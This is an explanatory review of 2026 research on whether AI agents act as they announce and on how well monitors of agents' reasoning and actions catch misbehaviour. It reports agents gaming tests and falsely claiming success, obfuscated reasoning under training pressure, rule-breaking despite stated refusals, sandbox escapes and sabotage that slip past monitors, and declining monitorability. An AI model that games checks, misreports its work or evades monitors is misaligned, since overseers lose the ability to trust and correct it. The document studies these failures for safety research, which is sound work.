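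Longer reasoning made these models much less accurate. With 256 tokens of reasoning, the larger model's accuracy fell to 18.0%, less than half its score with no reasoning. Both Qwen models kept writing until the software cut them off. Phi-3-mini, which often stopped on its own, also became less accurate with longer reasoning but still did better than when it answered immediately. The drop may therefore be weak evidence about current reasoning models, which can usually stop on their own.

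Qi's experiment separates the effect of a short statement from that of long reasoning, but not in the kind of agent companies now use. The models had no built-in reasoning, each task needed one call, and a wrong call had no consequences. A search found no 2026 studies that isolated a one-line statement of intent in a current reasoning agent. This is the central gap in the evidence.

Stating the next action in a single line will probably matter less after a model has reasoned, but nobody seems to have measured how much less. To find out, researchers could run the same reasoning model on tasks with many steps and vary only what it writes between its reasoning and each tool call. In some runs it would write nothing, in others it would name the action and its target, and in the rest it would write a neutral sentence of the same length. The researchers would count wrong tool calls as well as completed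 tasks, since an agent can delete the wrong file and still finish the job.

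## Does an AI agent do what it says it will do?

An AI agent usually does what it says it will do. In an experiment with poker-playing agents, the action contradicted the decision stated just before it less than 2% of the time. But what an agent says may not determine what happens. The agent may have settled on an action before announcing it, so that writing the announcement changed nothing. It may correctly judge an action to be forbidden and choose it anyway. Or the software that carries out the command may alter it after the agent issues it.

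### How often the action contradicts the statement

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played Texas Hold'em against one another. Under some prompts, the model had to reason, write its decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a separate line, and then issue the action in machine-readable form. The decision and the action differed 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

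These rates probably come from one of the easier tasks for agents. The model stated its move right before making it, had only four kinds of move to choose from, and didn't have to copy any names or identifiers. Even at 0.7%, an agent that took 10,000 actions would contradict itself about 70 times.

When Wang used a simple program to guess the decision from the reasoning itself, the apparent mismatch rose to 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The reasoning often mentioned several moves, and the program picked the wrong one. A person skimming the same text could easily make the same mistake.

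The agents were less reliable at drawing conclusions from their own reasons. In a separate test, they had to write down their chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot, the rule for deciding, and their decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the price at 16.7%. It restated the rule, to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the price by more than five percentage points, but then announced a call because the hand looked marginal.

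Errors like this made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Nearly all of Haiku's were on the cautious side. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of its decisions. Someone listening to these agents could therefore trust "I will call" as a forecast, but would have to check whether the agent's reasons supported calling.

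### Did the words decide the action?

Researchers have doubted since at least 2023 that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) summarises the earlier work. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models could give plausible reasons for an answer while leaving out the feature that had led to it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that how much an answer depended on the written reasoning varied with the model's size and the task. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) showed that unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody tries to provoke it.

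Researchers have more recently examined when an agent chooses its action. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, in a simple grid world. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole map, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down.

The researchers tracked the model's choice by interrupting its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and making it answer immediately. They counted the choice as settled once the preferred move no longer changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the choice typically settled 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes.

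In 753 of those decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the model committed itself to the move. In all but one, the model's preference had settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier. Some of this lead arises because a sentence counted as a commitment only if the model never mentioned a different move afterwards, which tends to push the commitment towards the end.

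A second experiment, however, indicates that the reasoning does affect the model's choice of move. Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move, and again made the model answer at once. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on the map. The results were similar whether they used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

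Both findings can hold because the model works out its preference at the halfway point from the text it has written by then. The first half of the reasoning can decide the move even though the later sentence announcing it does not. In the same way, a juror may make up their mind halfway through a trial because of the evidence so far, and different evidence would have led to a different verdict. In only 37% of decisions did the preference settle before the reasoning had mentioned any possible move. (Most of the early sentences described the map, so the borrowed text probably also misled the model about where it was standing.)

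An announcement written after the agent has settled on a choice should predict its action well. At the last point the researchers tested, the forced answer matched the actual move in every decision. But an announcement that late is unlikely to improve the choice, so most of the benefit would have to come from the listener effect.

A wrong announcement could still do harm, because the agent might well follow it. The researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was the correct one. The model always switched to that move when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases overall.

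### Acting on what the model represents

Okcu and colleagues also measured how well the moves fitted what the model seemed to represent about its situation. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to estimate where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From the agent's choices, they inferred how much it valued each possible situation. The belief-action gap is then

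value of the best move − value of the chosen move,

where both values are averages over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by how likely the probes judged each one. In an invented example from the paper, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right is worth 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

The average gap fell by 43%, from 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning to 0.268 when it reasoned first. In situations the probes had not seen in training, they identified the model's exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, so a sharper picture of its position does not explain the smaller gap. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on information it already had, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that built-in reasoning can narrow the gap between knowing the right tool and using it.

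The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The researchers estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, and the estimates predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, so part of the improvement may come from the better fit.

### When the choice comes before any reasoning

Some of a model's choices can be predicted before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These early predictions matched the probes' predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still change a fair number of choices.

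The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from using a tool. This reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none. The written reasoning often justified the new choice.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available changed the volume. Normally the model explained that it could not play music. After the push, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. An announcement based on that reasoning would have described the action accurately but misstated its cause.

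Other experiments find that the choice forms later. In *Why2Speak*, when a model reasoned before answering, probes predicted whether it would intervene little better than a text-based prediction did for most of the reasoning, then improved sharply at the end. When the model answered without reasoning, probes could predict its choice almost perfectly before it wrote anything.

When an error becomes predictable also depends on its type. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that needless tool calls by Qwen3-4B were hard to predict before the model reasoned and much easier afterwards. Tool calls that the model wrongly left out were already fairly predictable from the prompt, so the gain after reasoning was smaller. Reasoning can evidently lead a model to take an unnecessary action as well as to avoid one.

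Larger models also settle early on some questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Probes could detect the final answer long before a monitor could identify it from the text, especially on easy questions that required only recall. On hard science questions, the models appeared to work out the answer as they wrote. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that several families of reasoning models often settled on an answer in a single step, well before they stopped reasoning.

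If agents follow the same pattern, writing an announcement would make the least difference for routine actions, whose announcements people are also most likely to stop reading.

Probes can mislead, however. Han and colleagues tested probes on Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. One probe identified the candidate it was about to mention 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting only the next word. With Qwen3-8B on different questions, they found the reverse and could not determine why. The grid-world result on timing avoids this problem because it relies on forced answers, although interrupting a model could itself affect its preference.

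### When the agent's judgement does not govern its choice

An agent can also recognise that it should not do something and prefer to do it anyway. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using three open-weight models in a simulated workplace. Each scenario included an action that was technically possible but against the rules, for example because nobody had given the required approval. They asked each model whether to ALLOW or BLOCK the action, and used a separate prompt to measure which of several tool calls it preferred to make next.

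They then changed the models' internal activity. For each model, they worked out which small change made a verdict of BLOCK more likely and which made the model less inclined to choose the forbidden action. They applied changes of equal size while the model was choosing and compared the effects.

| Model | Judged the action forbidden but still preferred it (of 60 scenarios) | Effect of the verdict change on the choice, relative to the action change |
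|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 2.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 60 | 3.6%, in the wrong direction |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 35 | 1.0% |

The researchers designed the action change to influence the action, so it was bound to have a larger effect. But if the models' choices depended heavily on their verdicts, pushing a model towards BLOCK should have had more than a few percent of that effect. A probe trained while the models were giving verdicts still distinguished permitted from forbidden actions well above chance when they were choosing what to do, so the models had not simply lost track of the rules.

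The written verdict influenced the choice of action more than the internal activity behind it did. In another experiment, the models wrote a verdict and then chose an action in the same text. Just before the verdict, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's internal state with its state from a matching scenario with different rules. In Mistral, 10 of 120 swaps changed the written verdict, and in those cases the preferred action shifted strongly in the same direction. When the verdict stayed the same, the preference barely changed.

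Ten cases from one model are not many, and the swap changed the verdict only once in Qwen and never in Gemma. But when the researchers themselves replaced ALLOW with BLOCK in the prompt, all three models became less likely to take the forbidden action. Chen and colleagues suggest that the written word becomes a new input to the model's choice, whereas the internal judgement may not affect that choice in the same way.

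That is some support for having an agent write its verdict before it acts, since the mismatches in the table occurred when the model had not seen its own verdict. The support is weaker than it may seem, because the experiments measured how strongly the models preferred each action, and a model can become less inclined to take an action and still take it.

Other studies have found similar mismatches. According to *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models sometimes call a tool, or fail to call one, even when their internal activity strongly indicates that they should do the opposite. Okcu and colleagues examined three moves in which their agent walked into a wall. Each time, the model correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. It may not have used that information when it moved, but three cases are too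 few to show how common this is.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

In *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026), an agent broke the rules with its tools, then refused the request in its reply. With the models' built-in reasoning turned off, Kim gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmful tasks worded in six ways in Korean. Without tools, none of the models' replies counted as unsafe. With tools, the models broke a safety rule in 2.0% to 6.1% of runs on average, and in 5.8% to 15.4% when the request sounded urgent.

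In one run, Qwen3-8B's final message stated that it could not carry out the request. But the record of its tool calls shows that it had asked for approval, created an audit log and read two files, one of them restricted, without the approval it needed.

This is a single illustrative case, and the refusal came at the end, so it was a report on the agent's conduct, not an announcement. Still, someone who read only the reply would have concluded that the agent had behaved well. The zero rate of unsafe replies is also slightly less impressive because Kim's scoring program searched the text for expressions of refusal and compliance.

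### How much of this applies to stronger models?

Most of the experiments on models' internal activity used open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers generally cannot inspect or alter the internals of the leading commercial models, which are far more capable. Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that larger models also settle on an answer early. There is less evidence that a model's judgement only weakly influences its actions, because Chen and colleagues tested only three models of similar size.

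The evidence from commercial models is more encouraging but less detailed. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic says the model's stated reasoning is a good reflection of what it goes on to do. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it can examine the model in ways that outsiders cannot.

Strong models can still make slips. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes cases in which the model reached one answer but kept writing another. In one, it had worked out that the answer was 405 or 810 milliwatts but repeatedly wrote 81.0 and complained about the error. In another, it tried to type the name of one software setting and produced a different one. This happened in an estimated 0.01% of transcripts, and the model usually recovered.

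Commercial models also differ in how closely their actions follow what they know. On tasks that needed no tools, Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini made fewer than one unnecessary tool call on average, while a Claude 4.5 model without built-in reasoning made more than two. The tested models that acted less consistently with what they knew tended to make more unnecessary calls. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents, but the differences are a reason to measure each model separately.

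### When the software changes the command

Even if the agent announces the right action and issues the right command, the computer may carry out a different one. A command passes through several programs on its way, and each may interpret its punctuation differently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, give the example of a line of JavaScript, `console.log("test")`, that loses its quotation marks. On a Windows computer, this can happen as follows:

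1. The agent issues the command `node -e 'console.log("test")'`. This tells Node, a program that runs JavaScript, to print the word "test". The single quotes mark where the JavaScript begins and ends, and the double quotes are part of it.
2. The harness, the software that runs the agent, passes the command to Windows PowerShell 5.1. PowerShell reads it correctly and removes the single quotes, which have done their job.
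3. PowerShell starts Node with the line `node -e console.log("test")`, but does not mark the double quotes as part of the JavaScript.
4. As Node starts up, it splits this line into separate pieces. It takes the double quotes for markers of where a piece begins and ends, and discards them.
5. Node runs `console.log(test)`, which means "print the value of the variable called test". If no such variable exists, the agent gets an error message. If one does, Node prints its value and nothing looks wrong.

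The transcript still contains the command from step 1, so an engineer could compare it with an announcement such as "I will print the word test" and find that they match.

Yang and colleagues measured how often software changes an agent's command before it reaches the program it is meant for. They examined 47,828 commands that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had issued on Windows for six developers at one company. They reran the risky commands through the same steps, but replaced the final program with one that only recorded what it received. The software changed 1,199 commands, about 2.5% of the total. In Claude Code's Bash tool, one of the ways it runs commands, the software changed 12.0% of commands that contained code, certain special characters or long text.

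Backslashes often come in pairs in code, and the software sometimes merged each pair into one. Of the 663 commands that ran after such a change, 535 did the wrong thing without reporting an error. By contrast, commands that the software cut off for being too long always failed with an error.

Whether a command arrives unchanged depends heavily on how the harness passes it on. On Linux, harnesses that handed the whole command to the shell as a single item delivered all of the roughly 167,000 commands in the study intact. Others, such as those that typed the command into a terminal, sometimes changed it.

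A more capable model does not prevent this, because the change happens after the model writes the command. Yang and colleagues asked agents based on 15 models to repair a program and run its test file, "test_app (v2) & more.py". All 13 models they reached over the internet wrote a valid command with the filename in quotation marks. The software then removed the quotation marks, and PowerShell rejected the "&" as a special symbol. The agents began rewriting their commands, even though the originals had been correct.

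In a second task, the same 13 models had to save changes to a project with a message that contained quotation marks. They wrote the right command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success although the task had failed.

The fix is mostly in the harness. Yang and colleagues built a tool that delivers commands in a form the intermediate programs can't alter, for example by putting them in a file, and refuses to run any it can't deliver intact. When they replayed 173 failed test runs that contained an altered command, repairing the delivery alone made 137 succeed. Telling the agents exactly how the software had changed their commands made no clear difference.

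Reading the transcript more carefully would not have revealed the cause either. For 102 failed commands, two human reviewers agreed on the cause, which was the software in 56 cases. An AI judge that read the transcripts attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model and correctly attributed none to the software.

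## How much more does an automated monitor catch when it reads the agent's reasoning?

In the first large test, an automated monitor caught 95% of an AI agent's cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. Later tests confirmed that access to the reasoning helps. But the newest models write down less of their reasoning and have more control over what they write, so reading it now helps monitors less.

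The comparison gives one monitor different parts of the same record. An action-only monitor gets the agent's tool calls, their results and its final answer to the user. A reasoning-only monitor gets only the chain of thought, and a full-context monitor gets everything. Since the monitor stays the same, any difference in what it catches comes from what it could read. Reasoning that doesn't cause the action can still improve detection if it helps the monitor recognise what the agent is doing.

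### The first large test, and a warning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes monitoring one of OpenAI's most advanced models during its training. The model had to add features to software until a set of automatic tests passed. It found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work. A weaker model, GPT-4o, read each run to look for signs of cheating.

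| What GPT-4o could see | First shortcut caught | Second shortcut caught | Both together | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Out of 1,000 runs with a shortcut, the monitor would miss 400 without the reasoning and 50 with it. The last column is approximate because GPT-4o checked for any kind of misbehaviour, but a flag counted as correct only if the run contained one of the two shortcuts.

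The actions already contained the evidence of cheating. Once the researchers knew about the shortcuts, they could find them with a simple text search, which they used to decide which runs counted as cheating. GPT-4o had the same actions to read but missed 40% of the cases. So the reasoning mainly helped GPT-4o notice errors that were already visible, which means it raised n more than v in the model from the first section.

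Baker and colleagues then tried to train the cheating away by penalising an agent when a monitor flagged its reasoning. They used a less capable agent and tasks on which cheating was easy. A little of this training made the agent more capable, and it cheated no more than one trained without the penalty. With more of it, the agent still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning looked harmless to the monitor. The researchers therefore advise developers not to train strongly against what a model writes in its reasoning, even if the resulting model is slightly weaker or more expensive.

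The warning probably applies even more to announcements, because they are messages to users, and developers do train what models tell users. If a company also penalised every announcement that a reviewer rejected, the agent could learn to write acceptable announcements without changing what it does.

Developers can also put training pressure on the reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded some models' reasoning during training, and its investigation concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the investigation in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, where the reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

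### How to score a monitor

A test of two shortcuts in one kind of task is narrow. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced a much broader one. It has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The evaluations are of three kinds.

| Kind of evaluation | Example | What the monitor has to work out |
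|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers add the patient's own guess to a question about a diagnosis | Whether the guess influenced the answer |
| Process | The agent solves a physics problem that, according to experts, requires one of a few known theorems | Whether the agent used one of those theorems |
| Outcome-property | The agent passes the tests on a coding task that nobody could complete honestly | Whether the agent cheated |

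All three methods establish the truth without relying on the agent's own account. For example, if nobody could complete the coding task honestly, an agent that passes the tests must have cheated, whatever it wrote.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the other runs that it correctly leaves alone. Guan and colleagues multiply them:

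g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones, its TPR is 0.8, its TNR is 0.9 and its score is the product of the two, 0.72. A monitor that flagged each run on a coin toss would score 0.25. One that flagged every run would catch all the cheating but score zero, because its TNR would be zero.

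Unlike some common measures, this score does not depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in everyday use. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad runs and 99% of harmless runs scores 0.98. If only one run in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 runs contain 100 bad ones. The monitor catches 99 of those but also flags 999 harmless runs, which is about ten false alarms for each real one.

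Intervention tests are harder to score, because researchers cannot tell which answers the intervention changed. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model answers a four-option question, and the prompt hints that one option is correct. The model picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must therefore account for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the answers that match it. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those answers receives the maximum detection score.

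The true share could be higher. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed at random, the hint accounted for 80 of the 85 points, or 94%. A monitor could then miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still receive a perfect score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out the underlying difficulty, which is that researchers observe what the model did, but the monitor is supposed to detect what the model would not have done without the intervention.

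### What the evaluations found

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, monitoring only the agent's actions gave middling results across the full set of evaluations. The monitor did significantly better when it was given only the reasoning, without any tool calls or final answers, and it generally did best when it was given everything.

Longer reasoning also tended to make an agent easier to monitor. Companies can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model costs more to run, but it performs almost as well and is much easier to monitor. A weak monitor also improved when it spent longer thinking about a strong agent's run, and it improved more if it could read the agent's reasoning.

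Guan and colleagues found genuine misses in tasks where the agent lacked a tool or information it needed. Some agents falsely reported that they had done the work. Such a report takes no planning, so the agent doesn't need to write anything revealing first. An agent that makes a slip, such as copying the wrong identifier into a command, may also write nothing beforehand that would warn a monitor.

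Results also varied between developers. Among seven models tested on the evaluations that need no tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least revealing reasoning but relatively revealing actions and answers. Every monitor was an OpenAI model, and these monitors may have been better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

### Private reasoning and messages to a supervisor

The action-only monitors read everything the agents told users but caught less than monitors that read only the reasoning. In one of the impossible coding tasks, an agent tampered with the tests and told the user it had implemented the fix. In another run, the agent called a similar trick "arguably cheating" in its reasoning.

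Guan and colleagues also asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the models wrote in response. Detection improved substantially in many of the environments, though the researchers call this finding preliminary. Questioning an agent can evidently bring out information it didn't write down the first time, which a supervisor who sees only the agent's reply, and not its reasoning, may miss.

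An announcement addressed to a supervisor may therefore reveal less than the reasoning behind it. The evidence is indirect, because the final answers in these tests came after the actions and nobody asked the agents to announce anything. Messages to readers can also mislead a monitor that can read the reasoning. In OpenAI's own training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which text in the agent's final response misled the monitors. The text seemed designed to impress the model that graded the agent's work.

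A company that requires announcements would benefit from also keeping the agent's reasoning and having the monitor compare the two. If an agent reasons about how to get around a permission check and then announces a routine clean-up, the mismatch is a warning sign.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the reasoning-only monitor did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. So did the full-context monitor, which is the kind OpenAI uses in practice.

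Most of the decline occurred because Astra writes less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer samples of reasoning, matched for length, the difference between the models largely disappeared in several tests but remained in two, one of them on destructive actions. Astra also tended to describe questionable workarounds in milder terms. In impossible coding tasks, it often presented a trick as ordinary reorganising of code, whereas Sol more openly described getting round the rule.

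By contrast, action-only monitoring worked better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this improvement is not very reassuring. In one test of hidden sabotage, Astra scored better because it was worse at concealing what it had done, not because it tried less hard.

Another part of the improvement was real. In a test with medical questions, the patient's own opinion influenced Astra's diagnosis. Astra's reasoning often gave a seemingly independent justification, but its final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In this test, messages to the user had become more informative and private reasoning less so. The advantage of reasoning over messages can therefore vary between AI agents.

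Astra also breaks restrictions less often. OpenAI placed both models in simulated workplaces just after they had hit a barrier, such as a message denying them access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a harder test with planted opportunities to cheat, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

Better behaviour can make up for weaker monitoring, but only up to a point. Suppose a monitor caught 95% of Sol's attempts to get round a barrier and 80% of Astra's (both rates are invented). In 100 runs of each, it would miss about 3.2 of Sol's 64 attempts and 3.8 of Astra's 19. To keep the number missed as low as Sol's, it would have to catch at least 83% of Astra's attempts.

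Measuring a model's behaviour is also hard when the measurement depends on monitoring. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious problems in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing. If the monitor was less than half as likely to notice a serious problem in Astra's runs, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement. This problem affects the tests with barriers less, because an attempt to get round a barrier shows up in the tool calls.

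An agent can consider the right rule in its reasoning and still break it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated security exercises with limits on what it could attack. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra always considered those limits in its reasoning but often broke them. It tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, and 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Astra also often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

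### Less need to write, and more control over the writing

How much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning depends on two of the model's abilities. One is how much it can do without writing anything down. The other, which researchers call controllability, is how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning may contain.

Astra improved greatly in both. OpenAI tested controllability by giving models ordinary exam questions and a rule for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, the question asked for an official's name and the rule was to think about something else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, but it still answered correctly.

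Six months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had reported that none of 13 leading reasoning models complied with such rules more than 15.4% of the time. It called this low controllability good news, because models that cannot control their reasoning would probably also struggle to hide things in it.

OpenAI's later study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models could do more without written reasoning if they had become better at predicting text in the first stage of training. Some changes to their architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, could increase controllability, as could training on text that models had written. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

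A year earlier, Guan and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion. They followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability. The results may be compatible, because the November study measured the two abilities rather than monitorability itself, and OpenAI calls them imperfect substitutes for it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) supports that caution, finding that across 12 models the link between controllability and monitorability depended on which rule the models had to follow and which property the monitor had to detect.

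What companies can do about a fall in monitorability depends on its cause. If it fell because developers had graded the reasoning, they could stop grading it. OpenAI is fairly confident that this did not happen to a significant extent with Astra. If it fell because models got better at predicting text, developers are unlikely to give up that improvement to make models easier to monitor, since better prediction is one of their main goals.

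### The wider trend

Outside testers see a similar trend in models from more than one company. AISI tests new models before their release. In its report of 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that developers need to see what agents are doing because they cannot yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended.

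According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model AISI had previously tested could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

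AISI also asked models to try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Another recent model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, did so in 32%.

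The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs in the experiment. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI was also testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, so the danger lies mainly where simple actions can do harm.

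Astra's ordinary actions and answers became easier to interpret, but in AISI's test, newer models that tried to escape got past an action-only monitor more often than older ones. These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different tasks and partly different models. Together, they suggest that companies cannot simply switch from reading reasoning to watching actions.

### How far can anyone trust these tests?

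OpenAI still treats reasoning as a working safeguard, though it says its main one is training models to behave well. The case for keeping it rests largely on OpenAI having found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside text about something else. If that is right, Astra can conceal only misbehaviour that it could carry out without written reasoning, and a more complicated scheme would still leave traces in its reasoning.

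OpenAI's sabotage tests offer some support. Researchers told the models to complete a forbidden side task without being noticed. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that saw only the reasoning. But a monitor that saw the full record and was tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost nothing. The system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest level of alert, which summons the security team. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade.

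Simply telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write much less, which occasionally got it past monitors that read only its reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that if greater capability alone explains the decline, monitoring of reasoning is unlikely to survive another year unless someone finds a way to improve it. AISI's maths results make this a serious possibility. OpenAI's argument applies only to misbehaviour that requires written reasoning, and models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning.

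Another objection is that the tests use artificial examples of the harm a monitor should catch, because developers have no real ones before releasing a model. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers had generated them. A developer who used only the method whose attacks were easiest to catch could honestly report a nearly perfect monitor. AISI says that showing artificial attacks resemble real ones is an unsolved problem.

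Even a test with a clear purpose can be hard to mark. One of OpenAI's evaluations checks whether an agent obtained the user's consent before an action that needed it. When the researchers read the runs that the monitor had apparently got wrong with Astra, most turned out to be disagreements between the monitor and the program that marked it. Sometimes the two differed on which file operation needed consent. In other cases, the user had approved the action in a later message, which the reasoning-only monitor was not given.

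In a 2025 statement, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several AI companies, called monitoring of reasoning promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended using it alongside other methods. The 2026 results support the concern about fragility, but they do not show that reading the reasoning has become useless. With Astra, longer reasoning still tends to reveal more.

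How much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning also depends heavily on the kind of error a company wants to catch. An agent that deletes the wrong database by accident isn't hiding anything, so the tests of deliberate evasion matter little. The monitor's chance of catching the error depends on whether the agent writes down its mistaken assumption, and a model that writes less is less likely to do so. Most of the evaluations look for deliberate misbehaviour or hidden influences, so they are only an indirect guide to how many honest mistakes a monitor would catch.

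### What monitors use besides reasoning

OpenAI's monitoring no longer depends on reasoning alone. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes an internal system with several layers. The lowest layer is a set of probes that read the model's internal activity, like those researchers have used to predict an agent's choices. Above it are, in order, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a response by people.

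Probes are attractive when models write less because they can work even if the reasoning is empty. But Han and colleagues showed that a probe that seems to detect a decision may be detecting only the next word.

The reviewing model sees the agent's tool calls and their results as well as its reasoning. Monitors that could see Astra's actions did significantly better at catching deliberate sabotage than those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions were incriminating enough on their own. Seeing the actions helps much less when an agent does poor work on purpose, because the result can look exactly like an honest mistake.

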